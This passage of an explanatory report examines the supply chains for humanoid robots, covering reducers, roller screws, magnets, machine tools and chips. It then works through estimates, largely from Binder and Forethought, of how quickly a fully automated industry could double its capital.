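- In a cycloidal reducer, an off-centre shaft pushes a lobed disc around inside a ring of pins. The disc has one lobe fewer than there are pins, so it slips back by one lobe per turn, and 30 lobes give 30:1. Many lobes share the load, which helps the joint withstand shocks. Industrial arms often use a version called an RV reducer, which adds a planetary stage.
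- In a strain-wave reducer, also called a harmonic drive, an oval plug turns inside a thin, flexible steel cup and presses the cup's teeth into a rigid ring. The ring usually has two more teeth than the cup, so the cup slips back by two teeth per turn. A 200-tooth cup gives 100:1, with almost no play.

A strain-wave reducer is compact and precise, but its steel cup bends twice with every turn of the motor, or 3.6 billion times in 10,000 hours at 3,000 turns a minute. Laifual, Leaderdrive's closest Chinese rival, advertises a life of over 10,000 hours and an accuracy of 15 arcseconds, according to JCN Newswire's *来福谐波招股进行中* (2026). That is an error of about 0.05 millimetres at the end of a 70-centimetre arm. A robot running 80% of the time would pass 10,000 hours in 17 months, so suppliers may have to make gears for repairs as well as for new robots.

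To make the cup of a strain-wave reducer, a factory has to cut fine teeth into thin metal without distorting it. Knuhtsen and colleagues count about 13 steps in making the whole reducer. Unitree instead uses low-ratio planetary gearboxes, which many suppliers can cut on ordinary machines and which cost up to 80% less. These multiply torque less, so the motors have to be stronger and draw more current. Heat rises with the square of the current, and the original G1 could hold two kilograms at arm's length for only a few seconds before it had to cool down. Unitree has since improved the motors' magnets, windings and cooling.

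Linear actuators often use a planetary roller screw, in which threaded rollers sit between a threaded shaft and a nut. As the motor turns one of these, the other moves in a straight line with a force of

F = 2π × η × T / p

where T is the motor's torque, η is the efficiency and p is the distance moved per turn. A modest torque of 2 newton-metres, with 85% efficiency and 5 millimetres per turn, produces about 2,100 newtons, enough to lift some 218 kilograms.

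The load spreads over many threads, but only if they all match to within micrometres, so manufacturers usually grind them from hardened steel. According to Humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report*, a single grinding operation determines which companies can supply these screws. Leaderdrive is developing them, and about 80% of those it machines are good enough to use. At that rate, it would have to make 17 or 18 to equip a robot that needs 14. Designers could instead use ball screws, which are cheaper but wear out sooner, or only rotary actuators.

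Motors are easier to supply. Current in copper coils magnetises a steel core, which pulls on permanent magnets and turns the shaft. A humanoid has 40 to 50 motors and needs about 10 kilograms of thin electrical steel for their cores, judging by figures in People's Daily Online's *Humanoid robots fuel growth of related industries* (2026). A million humanoids would need about 10,000 tonnes, while China made 19.63 million tonnes of electrical steel of all grades in 2025. Electric-car suppliers already have automated lines for winding coils and stacking cores, leaving people mostly setup, repair and inspection.

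### How many humanoids current suppliers could equip

Denain and Rivière estimate a ceiling for each part by dividing the world's yearly output by the number each humanoid needs.

| Part | World output a year | Number per humanoid | Ceiling, humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal and RV reducers | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain-wave reducers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |
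| Torque sensors | – | – | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | – | – | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | – | – | 4.5 million |

The part whose supply allows the fewest robots limits total output, so manufacturers could build at most about 500,000 robots of this design a year, roughly nine times the likely output in 2026. Even that would leave none of the part for other buyers, including the makers of industrial arms.

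The ceiling for strain-wave gears may be too high. CFi.CN's *人形机器人爆发 谐波减速器国产替代加速* (2026) gives a 2026 capacity of 3.47 million gears for Harmonic Drive Systems, the leading Japanese maker. Leaderdrive's sales and the share of its capacity in use suggest that it could make about 625,000 a year, and Laifual could make 475,000 a year at the end of 2025. The three companies' combined capacity is about 4.6 million, enough for 380,000 humanoids. Smaller companies would have to make another 7.4 million to reach the total that Denain and Rivière use.

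Dexterous hands would lower the ceilings further. Denain and Rivière put the latest Optimus at roughly 50 actuators per hand. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* appears to count 50 for both hands together, which fits better with Counterpoint's figure of 22 degrees of freedom per hand. Either way, complex hands could at least triple the number of reducers in a robot. If each robot needed three times as many of every type, the ceilings would fall to about 170,000 humanoids for planetary and cycloidal reducers and 330,000 for strain-wave reducers. Most of the extra reducers would be tiny ones for fingers, which factories that make larger reducers may not be equipped to produce.

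Bank of America Institute estimates that a simpler hand with six degrees of freedom can perform 60–70% of a human hand's functions, which may be enough to carry boxes. Robots that took over a gear factory would also have to change cutting tools and fit bearings, so they are more likely to need the complex hands that put the most strain on the supply of gears.

Chinese suppliers are expanding quickly:

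- Leaderdrive's reducer sales rose 72.5% in 2025, and it is building capacity for another million a year. In August 2026 it announced plans for a Hong Kong share listing, as Gasgoo's *Leaderdrive Plans Hong Kong IPO* (2026) reports.
- Laifual's capacity grew from 13,400 reducers a month in January 2023 to 39,600 in December 2025, which means it doubled about every 22 months. Its revenue rose 80% in the first half of 2026, according to Laifual (2026).
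- EYOU, which makes complete joints, sold 95,000 in 2025 and expects to ship more than a million in 2026, Tao and Zhang (2026) report in *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom*. A million joints would equip about 33,000 robots with 30 joints each.

Until recently, these companies were limited more by demand than by factory capacity. Leaderdrive used only 68% of its capacity in 2025, and about 43% the year before. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and think a surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold. Demand from humanoid makers could still catch up with supply. If humanoid output keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach the 500,000 ceiling in about two years, and doubling reducer supply would delay that by only seven months.

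Automated machines do most of the cutting in a reducer factory, while people set them up, change worn tools, measure parts and assemble the gears. A new line probably takes one to two years, including time for customers to test its products. Force sensors depend more on manual skill. McKinsey says making six-axis sensors, which measure force and twist in every direction, involves little automation and a lot of calibration. Some simple parts take handwork too. People's Daily Online describes Lei Wen, who sews silver covers for humanoids in a Shanghai garment workshop.

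### Rare-earth magnets

The strongest permanent magnets contain neodymium, iron and boron. To make them, chemical plants separate neodymium from the other rare-earth elements in the ore, which takes many rounds of dissolving and extraction. Other plants alloy the neodymium with iron and boron, grind the alloy into powder, press the powder in a magnetic field and bake it solid. Magnets that must work in hot motors often also contain dysprosium or terbium, which are much scarcer.

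China mines about 69% of the world's rare earths and does 90% of the processing into magnets, according to McKinsey. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for several rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. According to Evidence Engineering's *Humanoid Robots in 2026*, Musk said that month that the controls were limiting Optimus production. China announced wider controls in October 2025 and suspended them for a year in November, so foreign robot makers can gain or lose access through a single round of trade talks.

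In the same month as Musk's complaint, Bank of America Institute wrote that magnets would not become a bottleneck in the near term. It was probably right about the total quantity. If a humanoid needs three kilograms of magnets, a million would need 3,000 tonnes, and the world makes well over 200,000 tonnes a year. But a robot maker outside China can still run short of magnets even when global production is sufficient.

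A new magnet plant takes a few years to build. The American company MP Materials began building one in Texas in 2022 and was making trial magnets by early 2025. Mines and refineries can take much longer. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley* cites the bank's estimate that new rare-earth capacity can take up to 20 years to develop. Pumps, furnaces and presses already do most of the heavy work, but people still run the chemical plants, maintain equipment, and handle and inspect many of the magnets.

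Designers can also use less rare-earth material. Motors with weaker magnets, or with none, are larger and heavier, which matters in a robot's arm or leg but much less in a conveyor or a machine tool. An industrial base short of rare earths could reserve its best magnets for machines that carry their own motors.

### The machines that make precision parts

A grinding machine finishes a hardened part by removing a few micrometres at a time with an abrasive wheel. Bank of America Institute says a few European and Japanese companies dominate the high-precision grinders needed to mass-produce roller screws and strain-wave reducers. China dominates magnets but still relies on foreign suppliers for the computers that steer machine tools. The Body Problem cites a US government commission's finding that Fanuc, Mitsubishi and Siemens hold 69% of the Chinese market.

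Grinders themselves contain precision screws, bearings and guides, so a shortage of these parts could in principle delay the building of more grinders, but the quantities are small. If a grinder finishes one roller screw an hour, runs for 7,000 hours a year and 80% of its screws are usable, supplying a million humanoids a year with 14 screws each would take 2,500 grinders. If each grinder contained a dozen precision screws, building all 2,500 would use 30,000, less than 0.2% of the screws they could make in a year.

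Accuracy is harder to reproduce than quantity. A grinder tends to pass its own errors on to the parts it makes, so a machine built from those parts could be worse than the original. Builders prevent this by measuring the errors and correcting them, partly in software and partly by hand. Skilled fitters scrape the sliding surfaces of a new machine, check them against a reference and repeat until they are flat to within micrometres. Scraping takes years to learn and, as with factory maintenance, robots would have few examples to learn from.

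Simpler processes could reduce the need for grinders. The German supplier Schaeffler plans to press strain-wave gears into shape instead of machining them, and to begin large-scale production in 2027, according to Humanoid.guide's *Schaeffler targets 2027 for humanoid gearbox production*. Presses need precise dies, but one die can shape many gears. Leaderdrive's method for making roller screws is reportedly two to four times as productive as the traditional one.

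Grinders can run for hours without an operator, but people do much of the work of building them. Enlarging a machine-tool plant may take only a year or two, but finding or training enough fitters could take much longer. Robots would help most if they could take over the fitters' scraping and measuring, which is some of the most delicate manual work in industry.

### Why chips are the hardest case

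Evidence Engineering estimates that chips account for only 5–10% of a humanoid's parts cost. Most of these chips control motors, read sensors or manage power, and chipmakers can produce them on older, cheaper equipment. The main exception is the AI processor, which may be in the robot or in a data centre.

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. Machines add layers of material, project a circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, etch the pattern into the wafer and alter the silicon's electrical properties. They repeat these steps hundreds of times over about three months. For the finest patterns, chipmakers need lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it delivers only dozens a year. Each uses a laser that hits tiny droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second to create the light, and extremely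 smooth mirrors to focus it.

Chip plants are already among the most automated factories. Overhead vehicles carry the wafers, and software routes them between machines. People maintain and repair the equipment and work out why some chips fail. Building the plants and their machines takes much more human work. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, started building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024.

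In the discussion of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a critic argued that chips could be the main obstacle to doubling the world's physical capital every year, because the industry is so complex and its lead times so long that more money may not expand it quickly enough. The critic acknowledged that the shortage might appear only after several doublings. Binder replied that chips, even if expensive, make up a small share of the capital required, and that the industry could make up for long lead times by building more at once. Another reply argued that less advanced chips should be easier to scale up, since older production processes don't need ASML's scarcest machines.

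Binder's point about lead times is sound. If chip capacity doubles every year and a plant takes three years to build, the plants under construction must have seven times the capacity of those in operation. Most would be far from finished, so if spending is steady during construction, the capital invested in them would be about 2.4 times the value of the operating plants. If operating chip plants were 2% of all capital, adding the unfinished ones would raise the share to about 7%, which a fast-growing economy could afford.

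However, something that makes up a small share of the capital can still be in short supply. If the maker of ASML's mirrors can expand by only 30% a year, the supply of new lithography machines can't double annually, no matter how much the rest of the economy spends. Binder acknowledged not having studied chips in detail, and said a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector of the economic data.

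Whether chips limit robot production depends largely on how much computing each robot needs. Binder's central assumption is that a machine needs one petaflop, or a million billion calculations, per second to match a human brain. A server with eight AI processors could then run 30 robots at once, and a million robots would need about 270,000 processors. Chipmakers sell millions of comparable processors a year. But plausible estimates for the brain span a factor of 10,000. If each robot needed 100 times as much computing, a million robots would need 27 million processors, and chips could limit production almost immediately.

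Older chips would be a workable substitute if the central assumption is right. Binder's server draws about 12 kilowatts, or 0.4 kilowatts per robot. If older chips needed ten times as much power for the same work, the 4 kilowatts per robot would cost about $2,800 a year at 80% uptime and $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. That would add 8% to the yearly cost of the $30,000 robot in the earlier example. A humanoid's battery couldn't power that much computing, so the robot would have to rely on a computer elsewhere in the building.

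To settle the dispute, it would help most to know how much computing a capable factory robot uses and how fast deliveries of advanced lithography machines grow when buyers will pay almost anything for them. If those deliveries fall well short of doubling each year despite heavy spending, the critic is right about advanced chips. Binder could still be right about industry as a whole if robots work well on older chips. This split result seems the most likely outcome at Binder's central estimate of computing needs, but not if robots need 100 times more.

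### The suppliers ranked by difficulty

The table starts with the easiest tier and ends with one that is close to the hardest. The times are rough estimates for building and testing new capacity with current methods.

| Tier | Automation today | Work people still do | Time to add capacity | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames, wiring and covers | Mixed | Sewing, cable assembly, finishing | Months | Soft materials, though redesign can help |
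| Batteries and cameras | High | Maintenance, quality control | 1–2 years | Equipment and refined materials |
| Motors, apart from magnets | High | Setup, repair, inspection | About 1 year | Adapting car-industry lines |
| Reducers | Medium to high | Tool changes, measurement, assembly | 1–2 years | Precision, and tiny gears for hands |
| Force and touch sensors | Low to medium | Calibration, assembly | 1–2 years | Few suppliers and no standard designs |
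| Roller screws | Medium | Grinder setup, inspection, matching parts | 1–3 years | Grinding machines |
| Rare-earth magnets | Medium to high | Running chemical plants, handling, inspection | 2–3 years for a plant, up to 20 for new rare-earth supply | Refining outside China |
| Precision machine tools | Low to medium | Scraping, alignment, testing | 2–5 years, including training | Reproducing accuracy |
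| Advanced chips | Very high inside the plant, low in building its equipment | Repair, process engineering, equipment assembly | 2–4 years for a plant, perhaps longer for its suppliers | Lithography machines and their parts |

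## Calculating how fast a fully automated industry could double

If robots could do all the work at the suppliers too, human labor would no longer limit industry's growth. Growth would depend on how quickly factories, mines and power stations could produce more of themselves. Researchers have estimated that speed from the cost of a single robot, from the capital of one industry and from the accounts of a whole economy. All three methods assume full automation.

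### How long a robot takes to pay for itself

The simplest estimate starts from a payback time, the time a machine needs to produce value equal to its own cost. Forethought imagines a $100,000 humanoid that can do any manual job. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. The robot works day and night, which triples that figure, and good AI control makes it twice as productive as an average worker, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. It pays for itself in

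100,000 / 240,000 = 0.42 years

or five months. If the robots can earn the price of a second set of robots in five months, their number could in principle double in that time.

The trouble is that the $100,000 price includes only a small charge for the robot factory, because the owner expects to use it for years. Suppose the owner normally recovers the cost over ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the number of factories would have to double too, so each year's robots would have to pay for a complete new set of factories rather than a tenth of one. If factory costs make up a share f of the normal price, the doubling time T in years must satisfy

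240,000 × T = 100,000 × (1 − f + 10f / T)

If f is 20%, an illustrative figure, T is 1.1 years. Even if the whole price were factory costs, T would be only 2.0 years.

Faster growth also costs more. To double in five months, industry would have to build new factories in weeks instead of the usual one or two years. Forethought judges that both problems largely disappear at a doubling time of about two years. After accounting for the engineers and managers that AI would replace, it estimates a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

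Forethought rightly gives this method less weight than the next one. It values the robot's work at human wages, which would not stay at $40,000 once robots were plentiful. It also can't show whether anyone could supply the steel, motors and electricity for twice as many robots.

### Comparing capital with the value it adds

Another approach is to divide the value of an industry's buildings and equipment by the value it adds each year, meaning its sales minus the materials, parts and services it buys. If a $1 billion factory adds $1 billion of value a year, and all of that goes into new factories, it can pay for a copy of itself in a year.

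Forethought applies this to US manufacturing in 2022, but prints the figures as $2.6 billion of value added and $5.4 billion of capital, which must mean trillions. American manufacturers paid $1.02 trillion in wages and salaries that year, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) series *Wages and salaries*. Hotels and other lodging businesses held $579 billion of buildings and equipment, over 100 times the printed capital figure for all of manufacturing, according to BEA data in CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*. The BEA's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* puts all private business capital at $33.7 trillion, so $5.4 trillion for manufacturing is plausible. Its *Real Value Added by Industry* puts manufacturing value added at $2.28 trillion in 2017 prices, which is consistent with $2.6 trillion at the higher prices of 2022.

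The misprint doesn't affect the ratio:

5.4 / 2.6 = 2.1 years

This is slightly too long for a doubling time, because factories built early on can help to build the rest. When growth compounds continuously, a stock that grows at a rate g doubles in

ln 2 / g ≈ 0.69 / g

years. Here g is 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year, which gives a doubling time of 1.4 years.

But some of the value added has to replace worn-out equipment. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *National income without capital consumption adjustment* subtracts depreciation as companies record it, and puts manufacturing at $2.19 trillion in 2022. The doubling time is 1.7 years on that figure.

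The calculation also depends on machines doing the work. If people did it and spent their $1.02 trillion in wages and salaries, only $1.6 trillion would be left to invest, and the ratio would rise from 2.1 to 3.4 years. Forethought expects round-the-clock operation to more than make up for the cost of robots, and better management by AI to make doubling another two to four times faster, so its estimate by this method is also a year or less.

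The method's main weakness is that it includes only manufacturers' own capital. Factories buy electricity, ore and transport from industries that have their own power stations, mines and railways, which would also have to double.

### The von Neumann growth rate

The most careful method counts the capital of every industry, using input-output tables, which are official accounts of what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. Von Neumann worked out how to calculate what is now called the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy described this way could grow if it reinvested all its net output.

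The calculation needs three matrices, or tables of numbers, with a row and a column for every industry:

- A lists inputs. Each entry is the dollars of one good that an industry uses up to make a dollar of its own output.
- B lists capital. Each entry is the dollars of one good that an industry must hold, as machines or buildings, for each dollar of its yearly output.
- D lists depreciation. Each entry is the dollars of one good that an industry needs each year to replace worn-out capital, again per dollar of output.

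If x is the list of every industry's yearly output and g is the growth rate, then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Everything the economy produces goes into materials, replacements or new capacity. The calculation finds a mix of industries, x, that lets them all grow at the same rate, g. If all the industries depend on one another, mathematicians have proved that exactly one such mix exists and that no other mix can sustain a higher g.

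An imaginary economy with only two industries, machines and energy, shows how it works.

| | To make $1 of machines a year | To make $1 of energy a year |
|---|---|---|
| Machine parts used up (A) | $0.10 | $0 |
| Energy used up (A) | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Machines held as capital (B) | $1.00 | $4.00 |
| Machines worn out (D) | $0.10 | $0.20 |

Suppose the economy makes $100 of machines a year. The energy industry must supply $20 of energy to the machine makers and uses a fifth of its output itself. Its output E therefore satisfies E = 20 + 0.2E, so E = $25.

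Of the $100 of machines, $10 goes into parts. Another $10 replaces worn-out machines at the machine makers and $5 does so at the power stations. That leaves $75 for growth. The machine makers hold $100 of machines and the power stations hold 4 × $25, also $100, so

g = 75 / 200 = 0.375 a year

and the economy doubles in 22 months.

Looking only at the machine makers would suggest a much shorter doubling time of 14 months, because they have $60 left to add to $100 of capital after paying for parts, energy and replacements. The whole economy grows more slowly because the energy industry produces a fifth of its output but holds half of its capital.

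The doubling time is sensitive to how much machinery power stations need and how many hours machines run. If power stations needed twice as much machinery, g would fall to 70/300 and the doubling time would rise to three years. If every machine ran for twice as many hours without wearing out any sooner, the economy would need half the capital for the same output, so g would rise to 0.825 and the doubling time would fall to ten months.

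### Results from the American tables

In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses US tables for 2017 to do the same calculation with about 400 industries. The capital includes roads, water systems and public power companies as well as private factories. Binder adds two industries, robots and data centres, to replace human workers. A $30,000 robot body replaces about four full-time workers. A server with eight AI processors, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130.

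The doubling time depends heavily on utilization, the share of available hours that equipment runs. Many American plants work one or two shifts a day. The "emergency" figures come from a government survey of how much each plant could produce if it ran day and night, with realistic stoppages for maintenance. The last row of the table shows the result with no stoppages, which no real economy could reach.

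| Utilization | Free labour | Central cost of robots and computing | Ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.33 (25 months) |
| Full use of existing shifts | 0.77 (11 months) | 0.72 (12 months) | 0.42 (20 months) |
| Emergency | 0.85 (10 months) | 0.79 (10.5 months) | 0.46 (18 months) |
| Every hour of the year | 1.38 (6 months) | 1.26 (7 months) | 0.69 (12 months) |

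These are yearly growth rates, with doubling times in brackets. Growth compounds continuously, so output rises by 75% in a year at a rate of 0.56 and more than doubles at a rate of 0.79.

These rates are far higher than ordinary economic growth, partly because the limited supply of workers gives today's economy little reason to expand its capital. Binder points out that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Construction and machinery make up 6% of American output now, but would make up 37% in the mix of industries that grows fastest. Shifting to that mix would take several years.

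Robots and data centres would account for only about 2% of output at the central cost. Binder wrote in August 2026 that even a tenfold increase in their cost would not affect growth significantly. The table doesn't really support this, since such an increase lengthens the doubling time at emergency utilization from 10.5 to 18 months. But a tenfold increase is a severe test compared with the half-speed robot in the earlier cost example, which does about 1.75 full-time jobs instead of four. That is like making the body a little over twice as expensive.

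The result doesn't seem to be specific to the United States. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using less detailed tables. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, where the data are unreliable, the doubling times ranged from 12 months in France to 21 months in Germany. Binder could not find good enough data for China, where most humanoids are made, but expects somewhat faster growth there because Chinese industry uses more labour and less capital.

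### Building delays, poorer ores and cleaner power

Those rates assume that every new factory starts producing immediately and that raw materials never get harder to extract. Binder tests both assumptions, starting from the rate of 0.79.

| Change | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Average wait of 1 year for buildings | 0.60 | 14 months |
| Average wait of 2 years for buildings | 0.49 | 17 months |
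| The same, plus 6 months for equipment | 0.46 | 18 months |
| Realistic decline in metal ores | 0.77 | 11 months |
| Oil and gas need twice as much capital | 0.73 | 11 months |
| Oil and gas need 5 times as much | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Oil and gas need 10 times as much | 0.41 | 20 months |
| All power from nuclear plants, at 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 months |
| All power from solar with 4-hour batteries, at 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 months |

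Delays matter because steel in a half-built factory produces nothing, while the same steel in a working machine could already have helped to make more steel. If all capital had to wait L years before it became useful, a growth rate of r would fall to the g that satisfies

g = r × e^(−gL)

With r at 0.79 and L at one year, g is 0.49. The figure in the table is higher, at 0.60, because buildings are only about half of the capital and the rest can start sooner.

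The average wait is roughly half the construction time, since builders install some of the materials just before they finish. A two-year wait therefore means about four years of construction. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that large data centres and new chip plants take several years to build. Even if every building in the economy took four years, output would still double in under a year and a half, so delays would slow growth but leave it far faster than today's.

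Metal ores matter even less. When the share of metal in an ore halves, miners have to dig and crush twice as much rock, so the capital they need roughly doubles. Copper is the most worrying of the major metals. The average copper ore was about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would mean mining about as much copper as people have mined in all of history.

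If the economy grew to five times its present size, new copper mines would need about twice as much capital per ton. At ten times, ores would be close to 0.1% copper, and below that level the metal is trapped in ordinary rock and takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy to extract. But mining is a small part of the economy, aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and iron ore is abundant. Dysprosium, used in heat-resistant magnets, is harder to supply because miners would have to process 50 to 100 times its weight in other rare earths, which they could stockpile or throw away.

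Energy is the serious constraint. Producers have already extracted about half of the world's recoverable oil, and Binder estimates that building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. Gas would last longer and coal much longer, but burning them on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. Nuclear and solar plants need more capital per unit of power, so they slow growth, as the costlier power stations do in the two-industry example.

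The solar figure is also optimistic, because four hours of storage won't last a night. Binder has accepted this criticism.

Binder's combined estimate doubles the capital needed for mining, oil and gas, which lowers the rate to 0.70. Including average waits of a month for equipment and six months for buildings lowers it further to 0.59, a doubling time of 14 months. With the same adjustments at current utilization, the rate is 0.45, a doubling time of 18 months.

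The doubled capital is supposed to cover both poorer ores and the switch to clean power, but it is too small, since Binder's own growth rates with solar and nuclear power are 0.45 and 0.50 before any delays. If delays reduce these rates in the same proportion, they fall to about 0.38 and 0.42, and a fully automated economy that ran on clean power and otherwise used today's methods would double in 20 to 22 months. Binder's August article also acknowledges that doubling would take such an economy closer to two years than one.

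People would also want to consume some of the output. An economy that reinvested only half of its net output would grow half as fast. Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months for this case, but that figure appears to leave out the delays and the effect of poorer resources. Halving the combined rate of 0.59 per year gives 28 months.

### Better production methods

The third part of Binder's series drops the assumption that robots would work exactly as American factories did in 2017. Companies chose those methods when labour was expensive and money was cheap to borrow. In a fully automated economy, robot labour would cost about 8% of a human wage, and capital would be the scarce resource. Binder considers four changes:

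- Companies could do without offices, personnel departments, driver's cabs and everything else that exists only because people work there.
- AI could run every plant more like the best ones. The top tenth of American plants get about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant does, and Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of the gap.
- Engineers could design cheaper buildings and machines that wear out sooner. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so almost all of the machine's work would come when it no longer mattered.
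- Factories could use more labour and less equipment, since labour would be so cheap.

Together these raise the growth rate to about 1.3 a year with short building delays.

Old production methods could raise the growth rate further. Since 1947, American industry has mostly progressed by replacing workers with machinery, which increases output per worker but also the capital needed for each ton of steel. As a result, the von Neumann growth rate has more than halved. Binder identified 97 products that are comparable across the decades and used a computer to choose the cheapest method for each from five sets of tables between 1947 and 2017. With most of the other changes included, the rate reached 1.7–1.8 a year. Binder's overall range is 1 to 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

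The lower end of the range is much better supported than the upper end. Removing offices and using old methods only for products that Binder could compare by weight or energy content, such as aluminium and electricity, gives a rate of 1.12, or a doubling time of seven months. The higher figures depend on how far engineers could cut down each type of equipment, which Binder took from estimates by the AI model Claude that were not based on measurements.

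Clean power would also undo most of the gain. The fourth part of the series starts from an economy without offices and other facilities for people, which grows at a rate of 1.15 a year on fossil fuels. With solar power built as it is today, the rate falls to 0.48, which means the economy doubles in 17 months. The range of four to eight months therefore applies to an economy that burns fossil fuels or has found a much faster way to build power plants.

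### How solar power could grow faster

If a solar panel takes ten days to generate the energy that went into making it, a solar-powered economy can't grow faster than 10% per day, however good its other machines are. Today's panels take about a year to generate that energy.

Binder notes that most of a solar panel's weight is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors. In an economy that doubled every few weeks, a panel would only have to last a year. The proposed panel is a plastic film that robots unroll and staple to the ground. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre and contains two light-absorbing layers, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Including a 1,000-kilometre power line and batteries made from iron ore, the system would take 10.4 days to generate as much energy as was used to build it.

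The factories that make it take energy to build too, and in a fast-growing economy they are always young, so they have had little time to repay it. If T is the payback time without factories and S measures how much the factories add, the fastest possible growth rate satisfies

S × g² + T × g = 1

Binder estimates S at 154 when time is measured in days. Solving for the growth rate gives g = 0.054 per day, so the system could double in 13 days, or 16 days with delays included. Moving materials between sites could lengthen the doubling time to about a month.

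This is a limit for one industry and doesn't predict how fast all industries would grow together. If energy were free but nothing else changed, the economy in Binder's model would grow at a rate of about 1.5 a year instead of 1.15. It would still take over five months to double, because machine tools and steel would limit growth. Binder suspects that production of complex goods such as vehicles, robots and chips would be the hardest to speed up.

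The design also needs technology that nobody has used on this scale. Researchers have shown that the catalyst in the batteries lasts for hundreds of hours, but it would need to last a year. The light-absorbing layers contain caesium and iodine, and known reserves of these would run out after a few doublings of the world's power supply. Seawater could provide more iodine, and other designs might avoid caesium.

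### Learning curves and smaller machines

Forethought expects growth to speed up as robots get cheaper. If a robot costs half as much to make, it can pay for its replacement in half the time, and the growth rate doubles. How quickly growth speeds up depends on how much production has to grow before costs halve.

In studies of past industries, costs halved after 1 to 10 doublings of production in chemicals, 1 to 2.5 in computer hardware and 2 to 10 in energy. For the economy as a whole, it took about three. The only figure for robots is one doubling, but it comes from an investment firm that hasn't published its data. Forethought settles on a range of one to five doublings.

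Suppose the doubling time halves after every three doublings, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months. By then industry is 512 times its original size and doubles in about six weeks. If the pattern never stopped, industry would double infinitely many times within six years. That is impossible, so the learning curve has to fail at some point.

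Forethought looks for that point by asking how many robots the Earth could hold. If 5% of the sunlight that reaches the planet powered robots that each used 100 watts, like a human body, there could be 100 trillion of them. That is a billion times Forethought's starting point of roughly 100,000 humanoids. Before robots reached that limit, the doubling time would fall to a few days on the slowest learning curve and a few hours on the middle one. On the fastest, it would fall to less than a second, which shows that learning curves are unreliable over a billionfold increase.

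Living things provide a more realistic limit. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit-fly populations in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Forethought concludes that robots could eventually double in days or weeks, and expects much of the improvement to come from smaller machines.

Small machines can reproduce faster than large ones. If engineers halve a machine tool's length, width and height, it weighs an eighth as much and its cutter has half as far to travel. At the same cutter speed, it finishes a part scaled down by the same amount in half the time, so it makes twice as much per hour relative to its own weight. A factory of small machines could therefore copy itself sooner and build full-sized machines later. But the errors in a half-sized gear must also be half as large, and suppliers already struggle to make the tiny gears in robot hands.

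Animals are a weaker comparison than they seem. A fruit fly starts from fruit and yeast, in which other organisms have already made the sugars, fats and proteins it needs. In factory terms, it has low closure because it imports its most complex parts. Algae are a better comparison, since they grow from sunlight, water and simple minerals, and the fastest double in a few hours. They show that physics allows very fast replication from raw materials, but they don't make steel, motors or chips. A doubling time of days or weeks is a reasonable guess at what physics permits, but there is no evidence yet that engineers could achieve it.

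### Testing the assumptions

The von Neumann method depends on four assumptions: dollar values can stand in for physical quantities, production methods stay fixed, returns to scale are constant, and automation is complete.

Using dollar values is less of a problem than it seems. If the price of energy doubled in the two-industry example, the energy industry's output would be worth $50 instead of $25, but each dollar of energy would need only $2 of machines instead of $4. The capital would still be $200 and the growth rate would still be 0.375, because changing the price of energy is like measuring it in different units.

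Dollar values can still hide a shortage inside a broad industry, as in the dispute over chips. Binder's figures give a rough idea of how much the number of industries matters. The American growth rate is 0.54 with 45 industries and 0.61 with about 400, but even 400 are far too few to reveal a shortage of a single part.

Economists have accurately predicted physical quantities from tables in dollars. Binder mentions that Leontief used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. But the US economy was growing at an ordinary pace, and nobody has tested the tables on one that doubles every year.

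Assuming that production methods are fixed makes the estimate too low, as Binder's third part shows. Companies would have a strong incentive to use less of whatever was scarce, and they could do so by switching to other existing methods, even without new inventions.

Constant returns to scale means that twice as many factories, workers and materials produce twice as much. Poorer ores and dwindling oil lower returns, while learning and research raise them. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* notes that standard growth models with research in them predict that doubling all inputs will more than double output, because a larger economy also innovates more. Research and learning would probably matter more than depletion over the first few doublings, because easy ores would still be available. Over many doublings, land, sunlight and waste heat would set limits that learning could not remove.

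Full automation is the assumption that matters most, and the calculation can't test it. Binder presents the estimate as what follows if machines can do all the work, and says that economists who expect slow growth are in effect predicting that machines won't. Vasco Grilo, who shared an interview with Binder by Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that Binder's work shows such an explosion is possible but shows "very little about its likelihood". That is a fair criticism, because input-output tables can show how much steel a robot factory needs, but not when a robot will be able to repair the steel mill. Until robots can do jobs like that, any one of those jobs could hold growth far below the rates calculated here.

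## Getting from today's economy to that growth rate

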